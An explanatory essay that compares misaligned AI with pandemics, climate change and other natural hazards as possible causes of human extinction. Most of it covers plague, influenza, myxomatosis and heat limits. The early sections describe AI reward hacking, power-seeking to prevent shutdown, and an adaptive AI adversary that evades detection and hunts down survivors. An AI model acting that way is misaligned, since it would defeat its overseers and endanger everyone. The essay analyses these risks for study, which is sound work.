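# Misaligned AI, pandemics and climate change compared as causes of human extinction

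## What human extinction would require

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Researchers usually divide its possible causes into those that arise without people, such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and natural pandemics, and those that people create, such as nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, as one way the species could end. In 2023, a statement from the Center for AI Safety grouped the risk from AI with those from pandemics and nuclear war.

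A stronger claim goes with this one. It holds that a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject, could end the species faster than a pandemic, climate change or any other natural hazard. (Climate change counts as a natural hazard here, although people cause it, because it has no aims.) Written out as an argument, the claim runs like this:

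1. A misaligned AI would act against people as an adversary.
2. An adversary adapts to the defences it meets.
3. Adaptation removes the limits that have stopped natural hazards short of extinction.
4. Extinction would therefore come faster.

Someone can accept the first steps of the argument for extinction by AI and reject the rest. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how intelligence analysts might detect a rogue AI, argues in general terms that such a system may work on several lines at once, at machine speed, and change its tactics faster than human defenders can respond. An AI with these abilities could still lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that AI would cause human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the book's explicit premises, according to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is that a superintelligent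 AI would be capable of destroying humanity. A reviewer for Lawfare writes that the book leaves questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

### Why a machine might act against people

Engineers often cannot measure what they want from a system, so they train it on something they can measure. This can cause misalignment, because the system can score well on that measure without doing what they want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) gives the example of an AI that earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Engineers notice and fix this in a weak system on a simple task. The worry is that they will not notice it in systems whose work people can no longer follow well enough.

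An AI with the wrong goal could act against people without hating them. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better at it if it keeps running and controls more resources. People can switch it off or take the resources away, so stopping them from interfering helps it achieve its goal. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that killing people might be the way to prevent their opposition that uses the fewest resources, much as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one.

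*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats "will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question. It also cautions against assuming that every capable AI must seek power. Mathematical results show that, in particular models, the best strategy often involves keeping options open, but nobody has shown that trained systems in general will find or follow such strategies.

An adaptive adversary is an agent that observes defences and changes its plan to defeat them. Very little in the history of engineering safety prepares people for one. Carlsmith observes that planes and nuclear plants can be dangerous but never try to appear safer than they are. The nearest precedent is computer security, where defenders expect an opponent to study their defences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also distinguishes AI from other technologies, which do not actively resist attempts to limit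 their effects.

Some natural hazards can get around defences without planning. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to hold back fast-replicating digital organisms by testing each mutant in isolation and deleting the quick ones. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and resume outside it. Real pathogens can evolve around immunity in the same way. But selection only favours variants that happen to survive a defence already in place, while an agent that plans can prepare for a defence nobody has used yet. Sienicki and Sienicki call the ability to anticipate opponents and revise a plan "strategic competence" and distinguish it from technical skill, so an AI could be superb at mathematics and still lack strategic competence.

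### Why killing 99% of people is different from killing everyone

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or ruins civilisation worldwide, but does not necessarily kill everyone. Public discussion often confuses it with extinction. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a scenario in which an AI centralises power in a way that brings down civilisation, though a great many people would survive that collapse. Bostrom's term "existential risk" is also broader than extinction, since it covers any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential.

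With about eight billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99% of them would leave 80 million, more than the population of France. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, pointed out in Scientific American that even a pathogen lethal to 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people. To cause extinction, a disaster would also have to kill these survivors, who are likely to be the people who live furthest away or have the best shelter. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that a process able to wreck global institutions would need some additional mechanism to eliminate the survivors.

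Luisa Rodriguez, in an essay on whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, shows how unlikely it is that many separate groups of survivors would all die out. In her example, a catastrophe leaves eight million people in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has, very pessimistically, a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people are instead in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% chance, the chance of extinction rises to 45%, but such odds are much less plausible for a group of that size.

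As Rodriguez says, the result depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A drought that kills one group of survivors would not affect a group on another continent. But something that deliberately searched for survivors would be a threat shared by every group, so their chances of survival would no longer be independent. Her calculation is therefore reassuring about natural hazards but much less so about an adaptive adversary.

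On many moral views, the death of 100% of people would also be far worse than the death of 99%, because it would prevent every future generation from existing.

### The smallest population that could recover

Biologists call the smallest group able to sustain itself a minimum viable population. Published estimates for humans range from about a hundred to more than ten thousand.

The lowest estimates of how many people a population needs to survive come from starship design. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage on a ship with room for 500. The simulation had strict rules about who could have children and when, and included one disaster that struck 30% of those aboard. A starting crew of 98 reached the destination in every run. A crew of 25 couples, with all inbreeding forbidden, died out in about half of the runs. The rules mattered at least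 as much as the size of the starting crew. When the simulation held births to an average of two per woman, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years.

The anthropologist Cameron Smith proposed that figure of 14,000 for a voyage of five generations. According to *HERITAGE* (2017), Smith thought a crew of 150 would always be on the verge of extinction if a large disaster struck. But he also told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds can probably survive for many centuries, and that many have. The two views are compatible. *World ships* (2020) explains that a sealed ship has no other territory to retreat to when disaster comes, whereas small communities on Earth have always had reproductive links with their neighbours.

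Under a rule of thumb in conservation biology, a population needs an "effective" size of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its capacity to evolve. *Spatio-Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size*, a study of otters, traces the rule to 1980. Effective size counts breeding individuals under idealised conditions, so the actual headcount must be several times larger. The Conversation converts the rule into 250 to 500 people for the short term and 2,500 to 5,000 for the long term. Some biologists would double both thresholds, while others defend the originals. Survival also depends on whether so few people would have the skills and labour to keep themselves alive, which *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* says earlier estimates left out.

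So the floor is uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred. This matters little here, because even 14,000 people are fewer than two in every million now alive. A catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.999% of humanity to leave fewer.

Humanity could be in danger before its numbers fell to the minimum viable population, because survivors would be scattered and have few reserves against bad harvests and disease. Rodriguez puts that minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, but her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She calls the work a first step and says she may have underestimated later shocks or the chance that frightened groups would avoid one another. A population below the minimum might still recover. She notes that some ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from a population of about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years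 ago.

### Origin, scaling and endgame

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides extinction into three stages and matches each with a defence. In the origin stage, something starts to cause harm. The defence is prevention, since people tend to avoid or stop activities that hurt them. In the scaling stage, the harm grows into a global catastrophe unless a response contains it. In the endgame, the catastrophe must reach the last people or leave them unable to continue as a species. The defence is resilience, which comes from people being widely scattered, with some isolated for months at a time or holding years of stored food.

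Prevention would not stop a large asteroid, because no human activity causes it, and response would not contain the damage, because it would be global almost at once. To cause extinction, the asteroid would then have to kill the survivors indirectly, by ruining harvests for years. A pandemic spreads in steps, which gives people time to respond, and it can kill only those it reaches. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the final stage of a misaligned AI catastrophe in a separate category, "agency risk", in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everybody. Such an actor can anticipate survival plans and respond to them, which the Black Death could not do when a village shut its gates.

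The probability of extinction from a given threat over a given period is the product of three numbers:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone or ends the species' ability to survive.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula and are not estimates. Say that over the next century a natural pandemic has c = 0.2, g = 0.1 and e = 0.001. Then p = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. Say that a misaligned AI is ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe, with c = 0.02, and has the same g, but that its ability to hunt for survivors raises e to 0.1. Then p = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The AI is ten times more likely to cause extinction because its e is 100 times higher, which outweighs its lower c. Whether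 e for an AI is close to 0.1 is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

In the formula, g and e are conditional on the threat having already got past the previous defence. This changes little for an asteroid. But an AI that has defeated the people trying to prevent a catastrophe has shown that it is more capable than a typical misaligned system, so g and e should be higher for that AI than for misaligned systems in general. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also note that they leave out interactions between the defences. For instance, travel restrictions that slow a pandemic might also slow research on a treatment.

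### Two meanings of "faster"

One threat can be called faster than another because it has a higher chance per year of causing extinction, or because less time would pass between the first harm and the last death. The formula above can be used to find the chance per year, but not how long extinction would take. For small probabilities, the chance per year is approximately p divided by the number of years, so the invented AI, at 1 in 5,000 per century, has a chance of about 1 in 500,000 per year.

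The threat most likely to cause extinction may not be the one that would cause it fastest. In an invented example, one threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a decline that kills everyone over fifty years, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone within a month. The first is a hundred times more likely to cause extinction, but the second would do so at least 600 times faster once it began.

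Speed and likelihood are still connected, because speed affects the response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that if harm appears and spreads very fast, there is little chance to respond, and g goes up. But they also warn about harm that goes unrecognised for a long time, such as a disease with a long incubation period, and about problems too slow for people to take seriously. A fast catastrophe is easy to notice, so an adaptive adversary, which could choose its pace, might do better by being slow and hard to detect. A short time from first harm to last death therefore would not show that a threat was the more likely cause of extinction.

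The point at which humanity counts as extinct also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that is extinct. A generation of young people who could have no children might live on for most of a century. Extinction would already be certain, but under the definition used here it would not occur until the last of them died.

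## Why pandemics have stopped short of extinction

To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach every group of people and kill almost everyone it infected. No pandemic on record has both spread to nearly the whole world and killed most of the people who caught it, though some have done one or the other.

### How the Black Death spread

The Black Death, an outbreak of bubonic plague, crossed Europe between 1346 and 1353. The plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, lives mainly in wild rodents and their fleas. The historian Ole Benedictow describes in *The Black Death* how it spreads to people. Once plague enters a colony of house rats, it kills most of them within ten to fourteen days. Their fleas go hungry for about three days, then start biting people. Those people fall ill three to five days later, and about 80% of them die within another three to five days. The first human death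 comes an average of 23 days after plague reaches a town's rats. People in most medieval towns took six or seven weeks to realise that an epidemic had begun.

In the autumn of 1346, plague broke out in a Mongol army besieging Kaffa, an Italian trading station in the Crimea, and then inside the town. The Italians fled by ship the following spring and took the disease to Constantinople. By the end of 1347 it was in Alexandria, Marseilles, Genoa and Venice. A ship from Bordeaux brought it to the south coast of England in May 1348. It reached Oslo that autumn, before it had spread through southern Germany, but did not reach Moscow until 1353. Some of these dates are uncertain. *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean* puts the arrival in Egypt and southern France about two months later than Benedictow does, and mentions an outbreak in Kyrgyzstan in 1338.

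Ships explain the odd order in which plague spread. A ship covered about 40 km a day, while plague moved at most 2 km a day along the busiest roads and about 0.6 km a day on minor ones. Winter slowed plague everywhere and stopped it in the north.

Plague also failed to spread where trade had ended. By Benedictow's account, the outbreak began on the steppe between the Caspian Sea and southern Russia, next to the Russian principalities. But the Mongol khanate that ruled the steppe no longer tolerated trade with Christians, so the disease stopped at the border and entered Russia five years later, from the west.

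### How many people died, and where

Estimates of the Black Death's toll range from under 40% of Europe's population to over 60%. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022), in *Pandemics and Cities*, put it at 40%. The historian John Aberth puts it at 51% to 58%, according to Dattani, a global health researcher who reviewed the estimates. Benedictow puts it at 60%, or about 50 million of 80 million people. In a later chapter, *How Many People Died in the Black Death?* (2023), he draws on about 300 local studies and calls 60% cautious, but concedes that only rural England has good enough data for a sound national figure.

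Medieval states did not count deaths, so historians infer them from tax lists, rent rolls and similar documents. Tax lists from the Tuscan town of San Gimignano for 1332 and 1350 suggest that 52% to 60% of the population died, provided that the population had stayed the same for most of those 18 years. Most lists are worse, because they name only the better-off heads of households. Benedictow adds 2.5% to 3% to the death rate among these men to allow for the poor, and another 11% to 12.5% for the women and children in their households. These corrections are reasonable, but they account for much of the difference between his estimate and the lower ones.

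Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues tested the high estimates of Black Death deaths without relying on written records in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (2022). Growing grain took a lot of labour, so if half the people in a region had died, farmers there should have grown much less of it, and trees should have spread over the empty fields. The researchers compared pollen from the century before the Black Death with that from the century after, using 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries. Grain pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. Elsewhere there was little sign of a disaster. The Conversation's *The Black Death was not as widespread or catastrophic as long thought* reports that farming held steady in Catalonia and Czechia and grew in Poland, the Baltic countries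 and central Spain.

Aberth still defends a Black Death toll of about 50%. According to Newser's *Doubt Cast on Death Toll From the Black Plague*, he told the New York Times that regions so closely linked by trade and travel could not have escaped, and that immigrants might have taken over the land of the dead. Immigration could hide heavy losses in some regions but not everywhere, because the immigrants had to come from somewhere. The pollen data do not cover central and northern England or the Low Countries, and nobody can convert pollen into a number of deaths.

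The two sides also disagree about the countryside, where at least three-quarters of Europeans lived. Benedictow holds that plague killed a larger share of people in villages than in towns, because its spread depends more on rats and fleas than on crowding. Izdebski and colleagues suspect the reverse, and point out that many of the best records come from towns. Guzowski, one of the pollen researchers, recounts that the evidence for Poland and Bohemia is so thin that historians disagree about whether plague swept through them at all.

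Everyone accepts that a few places escaped the Black Death, even though it killed most of the people it infected and nobody knew what caused it. Benedictow names Iceland and Finland, which had tiny populations and little contact with the outside world, and Dattani adds Greenland. If the pollen researchers are right, many better-connected places also suffered little.

If the Black Death killed 50 million people in Europe, it killed a little over 10% of the world's population, which was perhaps 475 million. Estimates that include Asia and North Africa go above 20%, but they rest on much less evidence. Izdebski and colleagues note that scholars have based some of them on a few badly hit parts of Europe.

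### The 1918 influenza and COVID-19

Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, writes that the 1918 influenza pandemic reached the most isolated human communities, infected nearly everyone alive and made a third of the world's population ill. Most deaths came within four months in the autumn of 1918.

Estimates of the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic have risen. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* traces them from 21.5 million in the 1920s to 50 million, and possibly 100 million, in a 2002 study. The case of Japan shows why. Official records there imply that under 1% of the population died, but Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts instead and estimated about 3.7%. The world had about 1.8 billion people at the time, so 50 million deaths would be 2.8% of humanity and 100 million would be 5.6%.

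COVID-19 killed between 19 million and 35 million people, according to the estimates Dattani cites. That is 0.2% to 0.4% of a world population of about eight billion.

Influenza in 1918 spread as widely as an extinction would require, but it killed only about one in twelve of the people who fell ill, if the toll was 50 million. Bubonic plague killed four in five of those who fell ill but missed whole regions. A new disease that infected everyone alive and killed 80% of them would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but about 1.6 billion people would survive.

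### Why an epidemic runs out of people to infect

Even a disease that killed everyone it infected could die out before infecting everyone. An epidemic grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. As it spreads, infected people meet fewer people who can still catch the disease, because many have already had it or died, and the epidemic shrinks.

Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody had yet had the disease. Let z be the share of the population that catches it by the end. In the simplest model, where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, each person on average receives R0 × z potentially infecting contacts over the whole epidemic. These contacts fall at random, so some people get several and others get none. The chance of getting none is exp(−R0 z), and the people who get none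 are the ones who escape. This gives the final-size equation:

1 − z = exp(−R0 z)

The equation 1 − z = exp(−R0 × z), where z is the fraction of people infected, has no neat solution, but z can be found by trial and error. For R0 = 3, z = 0.94 fits, since the left side is 0.06 and the right side is exp(−2.82), which is also about 0.06. So about 94% of people catch the disease and 6% escape. In a world of 8.2 billion people, roughly 490 million would survive even if every infection were fatal.

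A shortage of people left to infect protects humanity well against a moderately contagious disease but rather poorly against an extremely contagious one. About 1.7 billion people escape infection if R0 is 2, but only about 370,000 do if R0 is 10. That is still more than the largest estimate of a minimum viable population, but it is not far above the range of 8,000 to 80,000 survivors in which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not.

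### What the simple model leaves out

The figure of 490 million also depends on how many people survivors meet. The equation works for a lethal disease if contacts fall in proportion to the population, so that someone in a half-empty town meets half as many people as before. But survivors might move closer together and keep meeting just as many people, a growing share of whom would be infected as the population shrank. In this version of the model, a disease that is always fatal and has an R0 above 1 eventually infects everyone.

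During an epidemic, people who understand how the disease spreads usually try to keep apart, which lowers the number of infections. In 1918 schools and businesses closed, partly because so many people were absent. Medieval Europeans knew less about what to do, and some of their actions made things worse. Italians fleeing Kaffa carried the plague to the Mediterranean, and German merchants fleeing Oslo carried it to the Baltic. Survivors do sometimes gather once an epidemic has passed. After the Black Death, many country people moved to the towns, where there were jobs and empty houses.

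The model also leaves out the fact that people live in separate groups. A disease can die out in one group before anyone carries it to the next, though this protection weakens as groups become more connected. Iceland was remote enough to escape the Black Death, but 1918 influenza reached places just as remote, and people travel far more now than they did then. Isolation also leaves people with no immunity to a disease when it finally arrives. The indigenous population of the Americas fell by about 90% in the century or so after Europeans arrived, and the diseases Europeans brought caused much of this loss, along with war, forced labour and hunger. No other human population of that size has lost so large a share of its people to a catastrophe in which disease was a main cause.

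People also differ in how well they resist infection. One in five people with untreated bubonic plague recovered, and Izdebski and colleagues cite evidence that health and nutrition affected who died. A disease could kill everyone only if nobody had enough resistance to survive it, which is unlikely in a population of billions.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It describes a single epidemic, but plague returned repeatedly. Some later outbreaks may have been worse than the Black Death in particular regions, and according to Benedictow they wiped out any population growth for generations. The model also counts only deaths from the disease itself, so it leaves out people who starve because nobody is left to bring in the harvest. Europe did eventually recover, but Jedwab and colleagues found that its cities took up to two centuries, on average, to regain their former size.

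### Why lethal pathogens sometimes become milder

Pathogens evolve during an epidemic, and the changes can make them less deadly. The number of people each host infects depends on how easily the pathogen spreads each day and how many days it has to spread. Suppose one strain infects 0.3 people a day and kills its host in ten days, so each host infects three people. A milder strain infects only 0.2 people a day, but its host lives for twenty days and infects four. The mildest strain infects 0.05 people a day for 25 days before the immune system clears it, so each host infects just over one. The first strain spreads fastest at the start because it infects the most people each day. But once people who can still catch the disease become scarce, the middle strain tends to replace the other two because each infection leads to more new ones.

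This does not mean that every disease becomes harmless in time. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, following an argument that the biologists Robert May and Roy Anderson made in 1983. A pathogen would end up harmless only if it could become milder without spreading any less well. Often it cannot, because the multiplication inside the body that makes the host ill also makes the host infectious. Selection then favours the level of harm that gives the most transmission, and that level can be high.

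Plague, too, seems to have produced milder strains. Institut Pasteur's *The plague bacillus became less virulent* (2025) describes research on bacteria from the remains of plague victims. Late in two great pandemics, strains appeared with fewer copies of a gene that helps the bacterium spread through the body. In mice, this change led to 20% fewer deaths and longer infections. The researchers think such strains did better once plague had killed most of the rats, because an infected rat had to live longer to meet another. But the change may also have prolonged both pandemics, and most plague strains circulating today are still highly virulent.

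Selection for mildness protects only the host that a pathogen needs in order to spread. Plague can persist in rodents whether or not the people who catch it survive, so human deaths create very little selection for a milder strain. This selection also does not protect people from an engineered pathogen, whose designer could choose its properties without regard to how long it would last in nature.

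### The case of myxoma virus

The best measurements of a pathogen and its host evolving together come from rabbits. Myxoma virus causes a harmless skin growth in a South American forest rabbit, but in European rabbits it causes a deadly disease called myxomatosis. In 1950, Australian researchers released the virus at five sites to test whether it could control the country's wild rabbits, a European species that settlers had introduced. It seemed to die out at first, but it reappeared in December and within a few months had killed tens of millions of rabbits, perhaps hundreds of millions.

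The original strain of myxomatosis killed 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, a death rate few human diseases have come close to. It spread across much of a continent among rabbits with no history of exposure. Their numbers fell by more than 90%, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023), but they did not die out.

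Milder strains of the myxoma virus soon took over. Scientists could measure the change because they had kept samples of the original virus and could test each new strain on laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved any resistance. According to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022), the original strain killed laboratory rabbits in 10 to 12 days, while most of the strains collected between 1951 and 1980 took 17 to 28 days and killed 60% to 95% of them. Mosquitoes pick the virus up from sores on a rabbit's skin, so when a rabbit lived twice as long, mosquitoes had about twice as long to pick it up. The mildest strains spread poorly because rabbits fought them off too quickly.

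Even a "milder" disease that killed 60% to 95% of the people it infected would be the worst in human history.

The rabbits evolved as well. By 1961 the original strain killed only 71% of wild rabbits from one district of Victoria. Rabbits could evolve resistance this quickly because they breed within months of birth, and because nearly all the survivors of each outbreak passed on whatever had saved them. Humans take decades to produce a new generation, so resistance would evolve far too late to help them in a fast pandemic. They would have to rely on whatever resistance some people already had.

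Then the virus became more dangerous again. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) compared strains from the 1950s and the 1990s in laboratory rabbits. Most of the 1990s strains caused a usually fatal collapse of the immune system that resembled septic shock. Some killed faster than the strain released in 1950. In 2022, Kerr and colleagues reported tests of strains from 2012 to 2015. Three of the first five killed every laboratory rabbit, while another was mild enough that most rabbits were still eating and drinking when the trial ended after 19 days.

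There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. Kerr and colleagues doubt that the old and new virulence scores are comparable, because the newer strains kill partly by letting bacteria invade the body. Antibacterial drugs prolonged the lives of rabbits infected with one of the newer strains, but not of rabbits infected with the original strain. The scores also come from laboratory rabbits, and wild rabbits had become much harder to kill. Researchers usually interpret the record as an arms race, in which the virus became more aggressive because rabbits had become more resistant. Cooke and colleagues dispute that a strict arms race fits, because they found that resistance rose quickly for ten years, levelled off for at least another ten and then rose again after a new insect began to spread the virus.

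That insect was the European rabbit flea, which Australians released from 1968 because mosquitoes were not spreading the virus well enough. A second lethal rabbit virus later became available. Rabbit numbers fell each time, but they partly recovered from the first virus and again after the fleas arrived, and rabbits are still a serious pest in Australia.

The rabbits illustrate the difference between a pathogen and an adversary. The virus changed only in ways that helped it spread from one rabbit to the next. No strain could gain an advantage from being better at reaching the last rabbits in the desert, because a virus that kills its last host disappears with it. The Australians, however, noticed that their method was failing, worked out why and brought in something new. Even with this planning, disease did not wipe out the rabbits. But the Australians wanted to control a pest and never made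 an all-out attempt to find and kill every animal, so their failure is only weak evidence about what a determined adversary could do.

### Diseases that have wiped out species

Disease sometimes causes extinction. The clearest case is a chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and can stop their hearts by upsetting the balance of salts in their blood. The international animal trade helped spread it around the world. In 2019, Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which they presumed extinct. Other researchers have questioned how well the evidence supports those totals, but few doubt that the fungus has driven some species extinct.

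Black rats came ashore from a ship on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, in 1899, and within a few years the island's two native rat species were extinct. Kelly Wyatt and colleagues tested museum specimens for traces of a blood parasite that black rats carry. In a 2008 paper, they reported finding it in native rats caught after the black rats arrived, but not in any caught before. The timing fits the theory that disease killed the native rats, although competition from the black rats may also have contributed.

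Disease rarely drives a species to extinction. Katherine Smith and colleagues found that it played a part in only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. This is probably an underestimate, since nobody was looking for pathogens in most of the species that disappeared, but it suggests that a pathogen needs special circumstances to wipe out its host species.

Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker reviewed these circumstances in 2005. In the simplest models, a pathogen that lives in only one species and spreads less easily as that species becomes rarer always dies out before its host does. In the field studies they reviewed, the most commonly cited causes of extinction were a small starting population and a reservoir, another species that carries the pathogen and keeps reintroducing it. Both applied to the Christmas Island rats, which lived on a single island of about 135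 square kilometres alongside black rats that tolerated the parasite. Many of the lost frogs lived only on a few mountains, where hardier amphibians nearby sustained the fungus. The fungus also produces swimming spores, so a frog can catch it from the water without meeting another frog.

Humans meet one of these conditions for some diseases. Plague, for example, still circulates among wild rodents on several continents, so it could infect people again however few were left. But there are billions of humans, and they live in almost every climate on Earth. A natural pathogen would have to kill nearly all of them before the rest became as vulnerable as the rats of Christmas Island. It might have a better chance of causing extinction if another catastrophe had already reduced humanity to a few small groups.

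## Climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes

Climate change and the dust from an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption can affect the whole world, including isolated people whom a disease might not reach. But the harm varies greatly from place to place, and it would cause extinction only if it were fatal even where it was mildest.

### How far the world is likely to warm

In 2024 the world was about 1.3 °C warmer than before industrialisation, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The group projects 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2 °C to 3.4 °C, and 1.9 °C if governments keep every promise they have announced. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8 °C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).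 UNEP also thinks warming will inevitably pass 1.5 °C, the limit that countries hoped to keep to under the Paris Agreement. Even in the lowest scenario UNEP thinks possible, warming would peak at 1.7 °C to 1.8 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1 °C in 2024 to 2.8 °C in 2025, although IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* attributes 0.1 °C of that drop to changes in method.

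Much greater warming is unlikely, but scientists cannot rule it out, partly because they do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Their best estimate is that doubling the amount in the air causes 3 °C of warming, with a likely range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US government, puts the chance of more than 4 °C of warming at under 1%. One model predicts that a kind of low cloud would break up if carbon dioxide reached about three times today's level, adding another 8 °C. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) notes that the modellers consider this result substantially uncertain. Under current policies, temperatures would also keep rising after 2100, so that year is an arbitrary place to stop.

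### How heat kills

The body constantly produces heat and gets rid of much of it by sweating. Sweat cools the skin only when it evaporates, and it evaporates slowly in humid air. Scientists therefore measure dangerous heat by wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool the air. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed that a person could survive at most six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. Above that temperature, even someone resting in the shade cannot lose heat fast enough, and their core temperature climbs.

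Sherwood and Huber calculated that the world would have to warm by 5 °C to 7 °C before such conditions occurred somewhere every year. Later models lowered this threshold. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* describes studies in which warming of 3 °C to 4 °C brings such conditions to the Persian Gulf and South Asia, though not every year. Coastal areas around the Gulf have already passed a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for short periods, according to *Daily rainfall variability controls humid heatwaves in the global tropics and subtropics*.

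The 35 °C limit is too high for most people. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* modelled how bodies of different ages cope with heat and put the limit between 25.8 °C and 34.1 °C for young adults and between 21.9 °C and 33.7 °C for older adults, depending on the conditions. The 35 °C limit was least accurate in hot, dry weather. According to research cited in *Who Pays the Heat Debt?*, people who have to work outdoors in humid places may reach their limit at 30 °C or 31 °C. Heat can therefore kill many people long before any region becomes unsurvivable for everyone in it.

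A heatwave kills within hours or days, but people can survive one if they have somewhere cooler to go. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* stresses the importance of the air immediately around a person and of enough water to drink. Someone resting in comfortable conditions needs about a litre a day, and someone walking in the heat may need four or more. Air conditioning helps only while there is power, and *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cyclone that destroys a region's electricity supply just before a deadly heatwave.

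They also cite a warning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, that 50% to 75% of the world's population could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. Most people exposed to these conditions would survive. Even if 75% of today's population died, about two billion people would remain.

### Hunger, displacement and war

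Crop failure kills more slowly than heat, over months or years, but it can affect people far from the bad weather. In four of the world's main maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the harvest is 7% with 2 °C of warming and 86% with 4 °C, according to a study that Kemp and colleagues cite. A loss of that size would raise prices everywhere, and the poorest people would go hungry first. Trade and stored grain soften such shocks, but they would help less if harvests failed in several regions at once and governments banned exports.

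Displacement takes decades or longer. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf. Kemp and colleagues project that around two billion will live in such places by 2070, assuming high emissions and rapid population growth. Many would presumably try to leave. Rising seas would also force people to move. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) states that the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would raise the sea by about ten metres and threaten the existence of hundreds of millions to billions of people. The collapse would take centuries, if not millennia, so most of those people have not yet been born, and whole cities could move in that time.

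Decades of warming could contribute to a war that causes mass death within days. The evidence that warming causes war is mixed, and Kemp and colleagues call warming only a possible risk factor, especially where ethnic conflict already exists.

Climate change is unusual in that humanity's protection lies almost entirely in the endgame, the last of the three stages of extinction. Prevention has largely failed, because the harm arrives long after the emissions that cause it, and the warming is already global. Famine and war could kill enormous numbers of people, but the survivors would need less food and could move towards the poles or to higher ground, where conditions would remain survivable.

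### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

Kemp and colleagues think that researchers have paid dangerously little attention to the worst that climate change could do. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict. The IPCC had published 14 special reports, none of them on catastrophic climate change. They suggest that this is partly because the Paris Agreement drew attention to warming of 1.5 °C and 2 °C, and partly because of a professional culture in which scientists avoid seeming alarmist.

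Their argument does not depend on heat killing everyone directly. Changes in climate contributed to the fall of some past societies and to all five great mass extinctions. Warming could also set off other disasters, weaken many countries at once until their economies and governments failed together, or leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster, such as nuclear war. They want researchers to study these possibilities together, because a society that could cope with any one of them might not cope with several.

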